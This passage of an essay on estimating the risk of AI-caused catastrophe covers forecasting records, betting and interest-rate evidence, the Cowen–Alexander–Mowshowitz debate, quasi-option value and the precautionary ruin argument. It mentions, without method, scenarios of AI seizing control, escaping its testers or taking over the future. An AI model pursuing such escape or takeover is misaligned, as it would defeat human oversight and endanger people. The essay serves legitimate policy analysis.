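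Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with views on existential risk. The record therefore gives no basis for choosing between the estimates of 0.38 and 3 per cent.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that in the summer the best human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year at 5 per cent. AI solved one in September. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, but in AI this seems to work less well than reasoning from a theory about what more computing power will bring. They may also have made one large mistake about the pace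 of progress that led to all the others.

Underestimating capability is connected to underestimating danger, though the two are different. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts for the chance of AI killing more than 10 per cent of people within a five-year period, then asked again assuming slow or rapid progress. The first, second and last rows below show medians from its panel and its AI forecasters. The conditional figures come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the others from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

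| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, with no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI forecasters | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Someone who accepted the conditional figures and thought in 2022 that slow progress was nine times as likely as rapid progress would have put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2.8 per cent. After learning that progress was rapid, the same person should raise that estimate to 10 per cent. This is a counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind about AI risk, although nobody has tested the conditional figures.

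### Asking the machines

The AI forecasts in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the project Harford described in September. Each week, four leading models search the web and each submits a probability with a short justification. AIRO then takes the median. The 6 per cent for 2050 dates from 10 September and is slightly above the figure Harford gave two weeks later.

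In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's standard test, which is some reason to take AI forecasts seriously. But the test consists of short-range questions, and the four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. These estimates also aren't independent of human opinion, because a model that reads the web will come across the tournament's medians and may treat them as a starting point. Narayanan and Kapoor expected human forecasters to do the same, in which case estimates would converge without anyone having learned anything.

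A government most needs to know how far a particular safeguard would lower the risk (called d in the opening section), which is a question about causes. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year ago, AI systems did markedly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what it caused. No one can do that with AI policy, but the tests may at least show whether the models can distinguish causes from coincidences.

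AIRO also forecasts smaller disasters, and Harford thinks we might learn something about larger ones from these. The expert panel gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters gave 70 per cent. By 2050 we will know whether such an event has happened. How much we can learn from that about extinction depends on whether large AI disasters are bigger versions of small ones, as large asteroid strikes are. A power grid failure and an AI system deliberately seizing control might have very little in common.

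### Numbers that nothing can refute

Cosmos Institute contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to estimate that 36 of every 100 children died before age six. If Graunt had doubled the figure, the records would have shown the mistake. A p(doom) of 30 per cent can't be checked this way, because it is consistent with AI going either well or badly.

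The same is true of a single forecast of rain, as the essay more or less accepts. People can check whether it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which a forecaster says 30 per cent, whereas there is no comparable set of extinctions. Survival past a forecast's date provides a little evidence but, like the failure of past predictions of apocalypse, it counts for little against a moderate estimate. For example, humanity's survival to 2031 is only about 1.1 times as likely under a forecast of 0.1 per cent as under one of 10 per cent.

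Defenders of credences think an event can have a probability even if there is no set of similar cases to compare it with. In the 1920s and 1930s Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently defined a credence by the bets a person would accept, and people can bet on events that can't be repeated. Someone with a credence of 10 per cent in an event will pay up to 10p for a ticket worth £1 if it happens. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that credences have to obey the rules of probability, because otherwise a bookmaker can guarantee a profit. For example, a person who gives 10 per cent to a catastrophe by 2050 and 95 per cent to no catastrophe would pay £1.05 for two tickets that will certainly pay £1 between them.

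Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but there are other ways to find out how likely people think extinction is. One could ask them whether they would rather remove a 1 per cent chance of an asteroid killing everyone or remove the whole risk of extinction from AI. If they have no preference, they are treating the risk from AI as 1 per cent.

Ramsey and de Finetti established only that such numbers make sense. One person can consistently hold a p(doom) of 0.38 per cent and another a p(doom) of 95 per cent. Cosmos Institute is right that consistent estimates need not match the facts, and that many listeners mistake a report of somebody's confidence for a measurement. It is less convincing when it says that the Bayesian approach, which treats probabilities as credences, demands precise ones. Many philosophers and statisticians who accept credences allow a range, and say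 that giving a single figure implies more knowledge than anyone has.

A range can be enough to decide. Any p from 0.38 to 3 per cent leads to permission if L is ten times B, and to refusal if L is 1,000 times B. A range of 1 to 25 per cent does not settle the decision when L is ten times B, so the government would need a further rule.

Declining to give a number doesn't avoid the judgement. A minister who wants to maximise expected value, believes L is ten times B and permits the technology is acting as if p were below 9.1 per cent. A minister may instead permit it on other grounds, such as a view about what the state may forbid, without implying anything about p. But people who reject the numbers often have a view about them. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15 per cent, Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was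 about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They also write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, with no reference class.

Breakthrough Journal favours examining the routes to catastrophe over arguing about the overall risk. It criticises a 2025 RAND Corporation study that looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few warheads to kill everyone, but it thought AI might secretly make enough powerful greenhouse gas to do so. The journal asks why an AI that could take over factories to heat the planet couldn't also use them to build more warheads. It also thinks extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that killed a billion people would be catastrophic even if humanity survived.

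This is good advice, because people can criticise a step in a story much more easily than a bare percentage. Following it won't necessarily produce agreement, though. If a route to disaster has five steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole route has a 3 per cent chance. At 80 per cent a step, it has a 33 per cent chance, and experts could easily differ by those 30 percentage points on every step. A list of routes also leaves out any that nobody has thought of.

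### Betting on the end of the world

If nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe, perhaps people's investments show how seriously they take it. Cowen has made this argument for some time, and repeated it in August 2026 in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. Cowen argues that people who fear AI should buy "out-of-the-money puts", which give the right to sell shares at a price well below today's and so pay off only in a crash. They could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on these and keep the rest of their money in shares. Hardly any of them do, and Cowen suspects they don't really expect things to be so bad.

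The post responds to the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some chance that it kills everyone. On that view, buying put options to bet against shares would probably lose money, and would be pointless if everyone died. Cowen replies that most bad scenarios include a period of alarm before the end, when the options would pay off.

The strength of Cowen's challenge depends on a person's p(doom) and when they expect disaster. Suppose a one-year put costs $1 and pays $30 in a crash, and that ordinary crashes return 70 cents on average, because sellers charge more than the fair price. Hubinger's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within a decade is about 1 per cent a year. If half of all AI catastrophes begin with a crash that leaves time to collect, AI adds about 16 cents to that return, and the put still loses money on average. For someone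 who gives a 50 per cent chance within five years, AI adds about $1.94 and the put is a bargain. Cowen's challenge is therefore strong against people who expect disaster soon and with visible warning, but much weaker against someone with Hubinger's estimate. Such a person might still buy the put as insurance, if money would be any use in the crash.

Many people who worry about AI have bet on it instead. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) reports that the investment advice he has heard from them is mostly to buy, including shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. For an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. Shapira, who debated Masrani and Chugg and has a p(doom) of 50 per cent, agrees. In *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air* (2026), he expects AI to be the best thing that has ever happened to the economy until it stops obeying people.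 Cowen calls such bets easy, because shares usually bring a normal return even if the buyer's theory is wrong. Yglesias admits that worried people should find it a little embarrassing to have investments so similar to the optimists'.

The Economist answered Cowen in an article that also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*. It agrees that markets can price the milder dangers. Fear of AI-assisted hacking has helped double the share price of the security company CrowdStrike in six months, and a pessimist could bet against the debt of small banks that hackers might attack. However, insurers have begun to exclude damage from generative AI because they have too little evidence to set a price. Protection against the most extreme catastrophes would be worthless because nobody would be left to pay the claim.

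The economist Bryan Caplan gets around that last difficulty by having the optimist pay first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) explains that he paid Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, up front in their 2017 bet. Yudkowsky has to pay back twice the money, adjusted for inflation, if people are still living on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030. In 2026 Greg Colburn accepted the same terms, taking $250 and promising $500.

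The pessimist in effect borrows money and repays it only if the world doesn't end. Yudkowsky's loan costs about 6 per cent a year above inflation, while Colburn's costs at least 19 per cent because the debt doubles in under four years. If both could have borrowed elsewhere at 5 per cent, Yudkowsky's bet made sense for anyone who put the chance of doom by 2030 above about 10 per cent, while Colburn's makes sense only above about 39 per cent. So the fact that few people have taken Caplan's offer is no evidence that those with a p(doom) of 10 per cent are insincere. Caplan also notes that he has never met a pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years. But someone with a p(doom) of 10 per cent would still expect to have to repay the money with 90 per cent probability.

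Interest rates might reveal what investors as a whole expect. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish pointed out that people save less if they expect to be much richer later, and also if they expect to be dead. Lenders then have to offer more to attract savings, so either belief should raise long-term interest rates. In a standard model the rate above inflation is

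r = ρ + h + γ × g

Here ρ is people's impatience, h the yearly chance that everyone dies, g the growth of consumption, and γ how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 1 and growth of 2 per cent, the interest rate is 3 per cent. If AI raised growth to 10 per cent, the rate would be 11 per cent. Because long-term rates were low at the time, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect AI to transform the world, for good or ill, within about thirty years.

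Markets may have been as wrong about the speed of AI progress as the forecasters were. The test is also much better at detecting an expected boom than a feared catastrophe. Hubinger's estimate would add only about one percentage point to interest rates, and government borrowing or a change in inflation policy can move them by that much. Even a sharp rise would not show whether investors expected a boom or a catastrophe.

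## Whether ignorance is a reason to go ahead

Even if nobody can produce a usable probability of catastrophe, a government has to decide whether to let AI development continue at full speed. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, March 2023), Cowen argued that it should.

### Cowen's argument

Cowen thought most living Americans had spent their lives in an unusual period, in which American power kept them fairly safe and technology did not change radically. He expected AI to bring radical technological change, and thought events in Ukraine or Taiwan might end American dominance too. He built on this with an argument that has five premises and a conclusion.

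1. Nobody foresaw what fire, printing or fossil fuels would bring, and nobody can foresee the longer-run effects of AI.
2. Every specific scenario for AI, including extinction, is therefore unlikely.
3. Destruction is easier to describe than adjustment, so people who keep discussing AI's future talk themselves into pessimism.
4. Society cannot stand still, because the calm period is ending whatever anyone does.
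5. If Americans wait, China will build the technology, and no international agreement will prevent it.
6. Therefore Americans should "take the plunge".

Cowen accepts that going ahead with AI could do harm. Printing helped bring about modern science and industry, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and may have contributed to Europe's wars of religion. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have printing. He also supports work on making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

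The premise about storytelling describes a plausible bias but not its size. Someone who thought years of discussion had inflated their 10 per cent estimate tenfold would cut it to 1 per cent. If L is 1,000 times B, that is still ten times the break-even probability.

### Alexander's starship

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He used "safe uncertainty fallacy" to mean the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He wrote that people had made the same mistake about when advanced AI would arrive, by treating an unknown date as a distant one.

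Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would conclude that it must be harmless just because they had no idea what it would do. He then looks for a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind.

Cowen may have been relying on a base rate, but Alexander points out that the base rate depends on the reference class. Using the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming gives a risk near zero, while using the dozen or so times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor gives a risk near 100 per cent. Cowen's essay gives no reason to prefer the first class.

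Extinction is not necessarily unlikely just because it is one possibility among many. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who want uranium for their reactor, or the ship might be empty. With 99 harmless scenarios and one fatal one, a person who simply counted scenarios would put the danger at 1 per cent. If the same person divided the fatal scenario into 99 methods of killing everyone, the estimate would rise to 50 per cent, although nothing about the ship had changed. The total risk can also be large when each scenario is unlikely. If 200 separate routes to catastrophe each had a chance of 0.1 per cent, and no two could happen together, the chance of catastrophe would be 20 per cent.

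Alexander makes a similar mistake himself when he says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50 per cent. His rule would give 50 per cent each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will bring utopia" and "AI will do neither", for a total of 150 per cent. In 2023 he put the probability of extinction at 33 per cent, which he defended as a judgement reached after much thought, not a result of pure ignorance.

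Ignorance can also lead people to the opposite policy. The columnist Martin Wolf argued in *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (The Irish Times, 2026) that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. His argument is better than an appeal to ignorance alone because he also makes claims about how bad the harm could be and whether anyone could stop it.

The name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" fits Cowen's remark that extinction is a "distant possibility", but not his whole essay, because he never says that everything will be fine. Even if Alexander is right about probabilities, Cowen could still argue that the danger is coming anyway and that Americans should be the first to face it.

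### Mowshowitz on broad predictions

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered Cowen almost line by line in 2023. He agreed that printing and nearly every other past technology had been good, and that governments usually do harm when they get in the way. He disagreed about AI that exceeds human intelligence, which he thinks would act for itself and not just extend what people can do.

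Mowshowitz argues that a forecast can be useful without being specific. Nobody who saw the first controlled fire could have predicted cities, but an observer might have guessed that humans would harness more of nature and increasingly dominate other animals. He thinks it is similarly predictable that systems much more capable than people will take control of the future. The details could vary enormously and the result would be the same, just as an amateur's chess game against Kasparov could go many ways and Kasparov would still win.

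Part of his case, however, has the same weakness as counting the aliens' possible intentions. Mowshowitz suggests that if we are truly agnostic, we should consider all possible minds, most of which would not share our values. But engineers train language models on human writing and then train them to behave well, so they aren't choosing a mind at random. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, Alexander still thinks human values are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, but he also finds today's language models surprisingly friendly.

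### Whether standing still is possible

Cowen expected readers to ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answered that staying on the ground is not an option. Mowshowitz replied that if everyone must eventually board some plane, people should spend the time before departure making it safer. Mowshowitz agreed that AI progress could not simply stop. But Cowen's premise rules out only a permanent halt, so a government could accept it and still slow AI development for five years.

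The premise is also a forecast. In August 2026 Cowen wrote in The Free Press that "Not much" could stop or significantly slow AI. Even if some AI companies went bankrupt, he argued, the technology would keep advancing, just as Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. That may well be right, but in 2023 he had said that nobody is good at judging how radical technologies will develop beyond the short term.

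Cowen has made other forecasts of this kind. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he argues that much of the economy consists of inefficient sectors that will be slow to adopt AI, many of them run or subsidised by government. According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expects AI to raise growth only from about 2 to 2.5 per cent a year. If so, delaying the increase by five years would leave later incomes about 2.4 per cent lower. That loss matters, but it is small compared with the benefit of even a modest reduction in the chance of extinction.

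Recent events show that people can interrupt AI development or use, at least briefly. Thezvi's *AI #173* reported at the time that the White House used export controls in June 2026 to force two of Anthropic's models offline. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) says that OpenAI later paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. Neither case shows that anyone could hold back the whole industry for years.

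A long pause would also have dangers. Alexander guesses that during a 30-year pause there would be a 5 per cent chance that people destroy themselves with biological weapons, 5 per cent with nuclear weapons and 5 per cent through social decline. The combined chance is about 14 per cent if the three dangers are independent. He calls his figures "fake numbers", but they make the trade-off easier to see.

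By 2026 Alexander had lowered his p(doom) to 20 per cent. If AI would otherwise have removed the other three dangers, a 30-year pause would improve humanity's chances only if it cut the risk from AI from 20 per cent to below about 7 per cent. At the same yearly rate, a five-year pause would carry a risk of about 2.5 per cent from those dangers, so it would only need to cut the risk from AI to just under 18 per cent. Alexander thinks a five-year pause is an easy choice, and that even a 30-year one would probably be worth it.

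His 20 per cent estimate covers AI that would want to eliminate humanity. If that doesn't happen, he sees a 30 per cent chance that AI permanently limits humanity's potential in some other way, for example under a dictatorship. Together, these give about a 44 per cent chance of existential catastrophe as defined here.

### Whether rivals would build it anyway

Cowen (2026) repeats his argument about rivals in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, warning that governments may be tempted to slow AI although America's enemies won't. Many people who fear AI agree that competition is the main obstacle to slowing down. In July 2026, AI company employees signed an open letter in which they described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted and endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, although he wrote that before the Hugging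 Face hack he would have called a forced slowdown premature.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. An enforceable agreement would solve the problem, so the dilemma is a reason to seek one.

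A country that fears extinction may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a lead in AI is worth A to the country, and racing adds d to the chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose L. Racing is in its interest only if A is greater than d × L. If L is 1,000 times A and racing adds one percentage point to the risk, the country's expected loss is ten times its gain, even if its rival races. Anyone who says racing is rational is therefore assuming that d is small.

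People also recommend different policies in response to the same rivalry. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, calls for arms control of the kind that stabilised the Cold War. The economist Kaushik Basu, in *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, wants an agreement with China but thinks America should not race ahead even without one. He points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it had a monopoly on them, and that restraint came after others acquired the bomb. This is a single case, and it is not very reassuring if the danger is that nobody can control the technology.

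In 2023 Cowen wrote that international cooperation was not a real option. Alexander estimates a 15 per cent chance that negotiations would produce a well-designed pause if America approached China now. China has a reason to agree, because it is behind and would gain time, but American specialists regard it as a difficult negotiating partner. Alexander sees about a 40 per cent chance of such a pause before people lose the ability to stop AI. He has come to support campaigns for a pause, though nervously, because he fears that a badly designed one could give the lead to countries that don't take part.

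### What going ahead implies about p

The chance that a rival builds the technology anyway can go into the break-even formula. Call it r, and suppose that the rival's system would be just as dangerous and that the rival would keep all the benefits. Refusal then has an expected loss of r × p × L, and permission is the better choice when

p < B / (B + (1 − r) × L)

| Chance that a rival builds it anyway | Highest p if L = 10 × B | Highest p if L = 1,000 × B |
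|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 50% | 1% |
| 99% | 91% | 9.1% |

If r is 100 per cent, permission is better for any p below 100 per cent, so Cowen's argument can work without an estimate of p only if he is certain about the rival. If r is 90 per cent and L is 1,000 times B, a government that goes ahead to maximise expected value is acting as if p were below about 1 per cent. With the same ratio of L to B, someone who accepts the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent for p should go ahead only if r is above about 74 per cent. That person should refuse if Alexander's 40 per cent chance of a good pause means that r is 60 per cent.

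A more dangerous rival strengthens the case for racing. Mowshowitz gives an example, using numbers he doesn't endorse, in which everyone dies with 50 per cent probability if America builds advanced AI quickly and 75 per cent if China does. Leaving out the benefits, racing is safer only if the chance that China would otherwise build it is above two-thirds. Mowshowitz accepts that a country might face such a choice, but he objects to calling the 50 per cent undefined and then treating it as almost zero.

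By late 2025 Cowen was relying less on the argument from ignorance. In Conversations with Tyler's *2025 Retrospective* (2025), he said that people who worry about AI should submit their arguments to peer review, as climate scientists do, and that until then the "burden of proof is on them". He added that neither market prices nor the views of most superforecasters supported them. This is a more reasonable challenge than telling people to stop arguing, but by making it he gives up the claim that nobody can know. Peer review can't improve a forecast that is impossible to make, and superforecasters' opinions are evidence only if they can judge the question.

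Alexander returned to the point about ignorance in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker in autumn 2026. He recalled that Pinker had doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple sums, which later models did overcome. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument for expecting that to happen just before AI reaches human ability.

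### Following a rule without believing the bound

Supporters of an innovation principle have a better answer, that going ahead does not commit anyone to a belief about p. In the same way, a jury may acquit a defendant whom most of its members think guilty, because the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The acquittal does not show that the jurors thought the defendant was probably innocent. They followed a rule that society keeps because it works better over many trials than letting each jury act on its best guess.

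In the same way, a minister who permits AI need only believe that governments which let new technologies go ahead have done better than those which tried to judge each one. This fits *Stubborn Attachments*, and Alexander's starship example doesn't refute it, because no rule for starships has a long record of success.

The defence works only if AI is the same kind of case as those the rule's record is based on, and Cowen's essay makes that harder to argue. He says that AI ends a long period without radical technological change, so the many successful products of that period are poor evidence. He cites fire, printing and fossil fuels instead. By the statistical standard used earlier, three cases without an existential catastrophe can't rule out a p as high as about 63 per cent.

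Basu makes a related objection with the philosopher Bertrand Russell's story about chickens that get used to a farmer's friendly pat every morning, until one day he wrings their necks. Cowen could reply that people have long experience of why technology tends to help them, while the chickens knew nothing about the farmer's reasons. Mowshowitz would answer that technology has helped because people were directing it, and that advanced AI might change that.

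## What changes when a mistake cannot be undone

The main objection to favouring innovation by default is that societies are like the chickens in Russell's story, which could learn from every morning except the last one. The rule's good record comes from cases where people could correct the harm. If a technology killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the error, so the record gives no guidance on whether to take that risk. Bostrom argued in an early paper, *Existential Risks*, that dangers of this kind have features that make ordinary risk management ineffective.

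Deaths from asbestos could not be undone, but trial and error still worked because other people learned from those deaths and could act on what they learned. The objection to relying on trial and error therefore concerns mistakes that destroy either the people who would learn or their power to change course. A permanent dictatorship that ruled with the help of AI would be such a mistake even if it killed nobody.

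The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is trivially irreversible because time runs one way. He identifies two more useful meanings. Economists call a harm irreversible if it removes choices that people may want later. Environmental ethicists use the term for losses that are different in kind from others, such as the extinction of a species, though Sunstein adds that this doesn't make them infinitely bad. Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses, but only the first is suited to calculation.

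### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own, now called quasi-option value. The economist Claude Henry published the same idea that year.

Suppose that a technology brings a benefit of 10 in its first period of use. In the second period it brings 100 if it turns out to be safe and costs 80 if it turns out to be dangerous, with equal chances. Nobody can withdraw it once it has been built. The expected value of going ahead now is

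10 + (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 80) = 20

A government that waits gives up the first 10. But if it will know the answer by the second period, it can build the technology if it is safe and refuse it if it is dangerous. The expected value of waiting is then

(0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 0) = 50

| Choice | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 10 | +100 or −80 | 20 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then go ahead | 0 | +100 or −80 | 10 |
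| Wait, learn the answer, then decide | 0 | +100 or 0 | 50 |

The quasi-option value is 40, the difference between waiting with the answer and waiting without it. The net gain from waiting is only 30, because waiting with the answer is worth 50 and going ahead now is worth 20. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* to correct another economist who had confused the two. The net gain from waiting can be negative even though quasi-option value never is. If the first period were worth 45 instead of 10, the quasi-option value would still be 40, but going ahead would be worth 55 and waiting 50. Arrow and Fisher never claimed that people should avoid every irreversible step.

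Analysts who ignore the chance to learn consistently err in favour of building. They replace the uncertain future with its average, which is 10 here, and so value waiting at 10 instead of 50. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts, including him, have done this.

Whether to wait still depends on p, the chance that the technology is dangerous. Going ahead is worth 10 + 100 × (1 − p) − 80 × p, and waiting for the answer is worth 100 × (1 − p), so going ahead is better only if p is below 10/80, or 12.5 per cent. If the only alternative were permanent refusal, going ahead would be better for any p below about 61 per cent. The chance to learn therefore cuts the acceptable risk to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. A government that knew nothing about p could not use either threshold.

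Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turns the idea into a policy he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When regulators don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, they should give up something now to keep the option of preventing it later. In the example above, the government gives up 10 by waiting. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar reasoning to AI and think that anyone who believes transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep governments' options open.

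### When only building gives the answer

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists three conditions for quasi-option value in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. The future must be uncertain, the step must be irreversible, and there must be a chance to learn more before taking it. If the government learns nothing by waiting, it has given up 10 and still faces the same gamble.

Waiting also loses its advantage if the government can learn the answer only by building the technology. Going ahead then has an expected value of 20, compared with 10 for delaying and zero for refusing permanently, so going ahead is best. But if the dangerous outcome caused a loss of 8,000 instead of 80, going ahead would have an expected value of −3,940, and permanent refusal would be the best choice.

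Fisher and Hanemann thought people often overstate how much they have to build in order to learn. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. But biologists can study the medicinal properties of plants in a forest without cutting it down, and people can learn from this research how much they would lose by clearing the forest. They add that even when people have to build something, a little may be enough.

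Researchers can study how to control existing AI systems during a pause in building more powerful ones, but some dangers may appear only in the more powerful systems. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research organisation, to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from companies and spreading power among more companies and countries. By the logic of quasi-option value, the benefit of such a delay depends on what people would learn or prepare in the meantime.

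A small trial can rescue much of the value of waiting. Suppose that building a share s of the technology in the first period reveals the answer. The trial earns 10 × s. If the technology is safe, the government builds the rest and gains 100. If it is dangerous, the government stops, but the part already built remains and costs 80 × s. The expected value is

(10 × s) + (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 80 × s) = 50 − 30 × s

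A trial at 5 per cent of full scale is worth 48.5, far more than the 20 from building everything at once. If the government can also dismantle the trial, it is worth 50.5, slightly more than waiting for free information. Such a trial answers the objection because it makes the mistake recoverable. Supporters of innovation can fairly say that much technology develops this way.

The answer fails if the trial can cause the full loss. A 5 per cent trial that might cause the whole loss of 80 is worth only 10.5, because it carries all the danger and brings little of the benefit. A laboratory that tests a pathogen able to spread worldwide faces this problem, and a company that tests an AI system able to escape its control might face it too. A trial can also miss harms that appear late. Asbestos could have passed a ten-year trial because its cancers take so long to appear.

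Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a firm that learns both by expanding a technology and by letting time pass. Expansion is irreversible, and the firm either bears too little of the harm or takes too much of the gain. They prove that a regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the technology's growth in each period that the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The cap restrains a firm that wants to expand faster than is good for society, while still letting firms go more slowly. A firm that does so usually has a reason, such as bad news of its own, and its caution also benefits everyone else. In their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), they found that without a hard limit on quantity, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

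This result is a better reason to take small steps than a general preference for gradual change. But the regulator in the model starts with a probability that the technology is good, and harm grows smoothly from zero as the technology expands. The model therefore doesn't cover an AI system that is harmless up to some level of ability and catastrophic just beyond it.

### How small risks add up

If each new technology has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the chance of surviving 100 of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

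| Risk from each technology | Survive 10 | Survive 100 | Survive 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Hayek feared that a long series of bans, each reasonable on its own, would take away a freedom that nobody had decided to give up. Permissions can add up in a similar way. Officials who judge each technology separately may find a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe acceptable every time, and the series can end in catastrophe even though nobody decided to accept the combined risk.

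*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the only safeguard against dangerous technology was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". If officials are right 99 per cent of the time, they have a 37 per cent chance of getting 100 decisions in a row right, so von Neumann's advice works well where people can survive a wrong decision.

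The figures are based on a risk that never falls. If each invention makes the next one safer, as Deutsch hopes, the total risk can stay low, but only if the risk per invention falls quickly enough.

### The ruin argument

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, has built the best-known case for precaution on this arithmetic. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) compare humanity to a gambler who can't return to the game after losing everything, a loss they call ruin.

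1. A society that keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined.
2. Ruin lasts for ever, so the harm it does is infinite.
3. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.
4. Evidence of ruin arrives too late for anyone to use it.
5. Therefore nobody should take an action that might cause ruin unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe, and the people who propose the action have to show this.

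In *Risky Business*, the philosophers Read and Burnham illustrate the first step with a man who jumps from a two-storey building. He may survive once, but he will die if he does it often enough.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that distrust of models can be a reason for more caution. If the possible damage from a technology follows a bell curve, with ruin four standard deviations above the average, the chance of ruin is about 0.003 per cent. If people then learn that their models are poor and double the standard deviation, ruin is only two standard deviations above the average and its chance rises to about 2.3 per cent, although the average is the same. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats ignorance as a reason to go ahead, provided that the ignorance makes extreme outcomes more likely.

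"The Precautionary Principle" limits precaution to cases where harm could spread through a whole system and could not be reversed. Nuclear power in small amounts falls outside the principle because accidents are local and engineers have studied them thoroughly, so the principle does not support Germany's reactor closures. Genetically modified crops fall within it because they can breed with wild plants and spread, and because almost 90 per cent of American maize was already modified in 2014. An AI system that most of the world relied on would also require precaution under this test, however good the record of earlier software.

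The first and third steps are too strong. Ruin is certain only if the risks don't shrink fast enough, and the harm from extinction is not infinite, because the Earth will not remain habitable forever. The fourth step is more defensible, and it is the step on which the objection to trial and error depends.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would happen if people discovered something that made destruction easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, the metaphor Deutsch criticised. People have not yet drawn a black ball, one that destroys civilisation, and Bostrom attributes this to luck, not careful policy. He writes that "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," so people can't return a ball to the urn.

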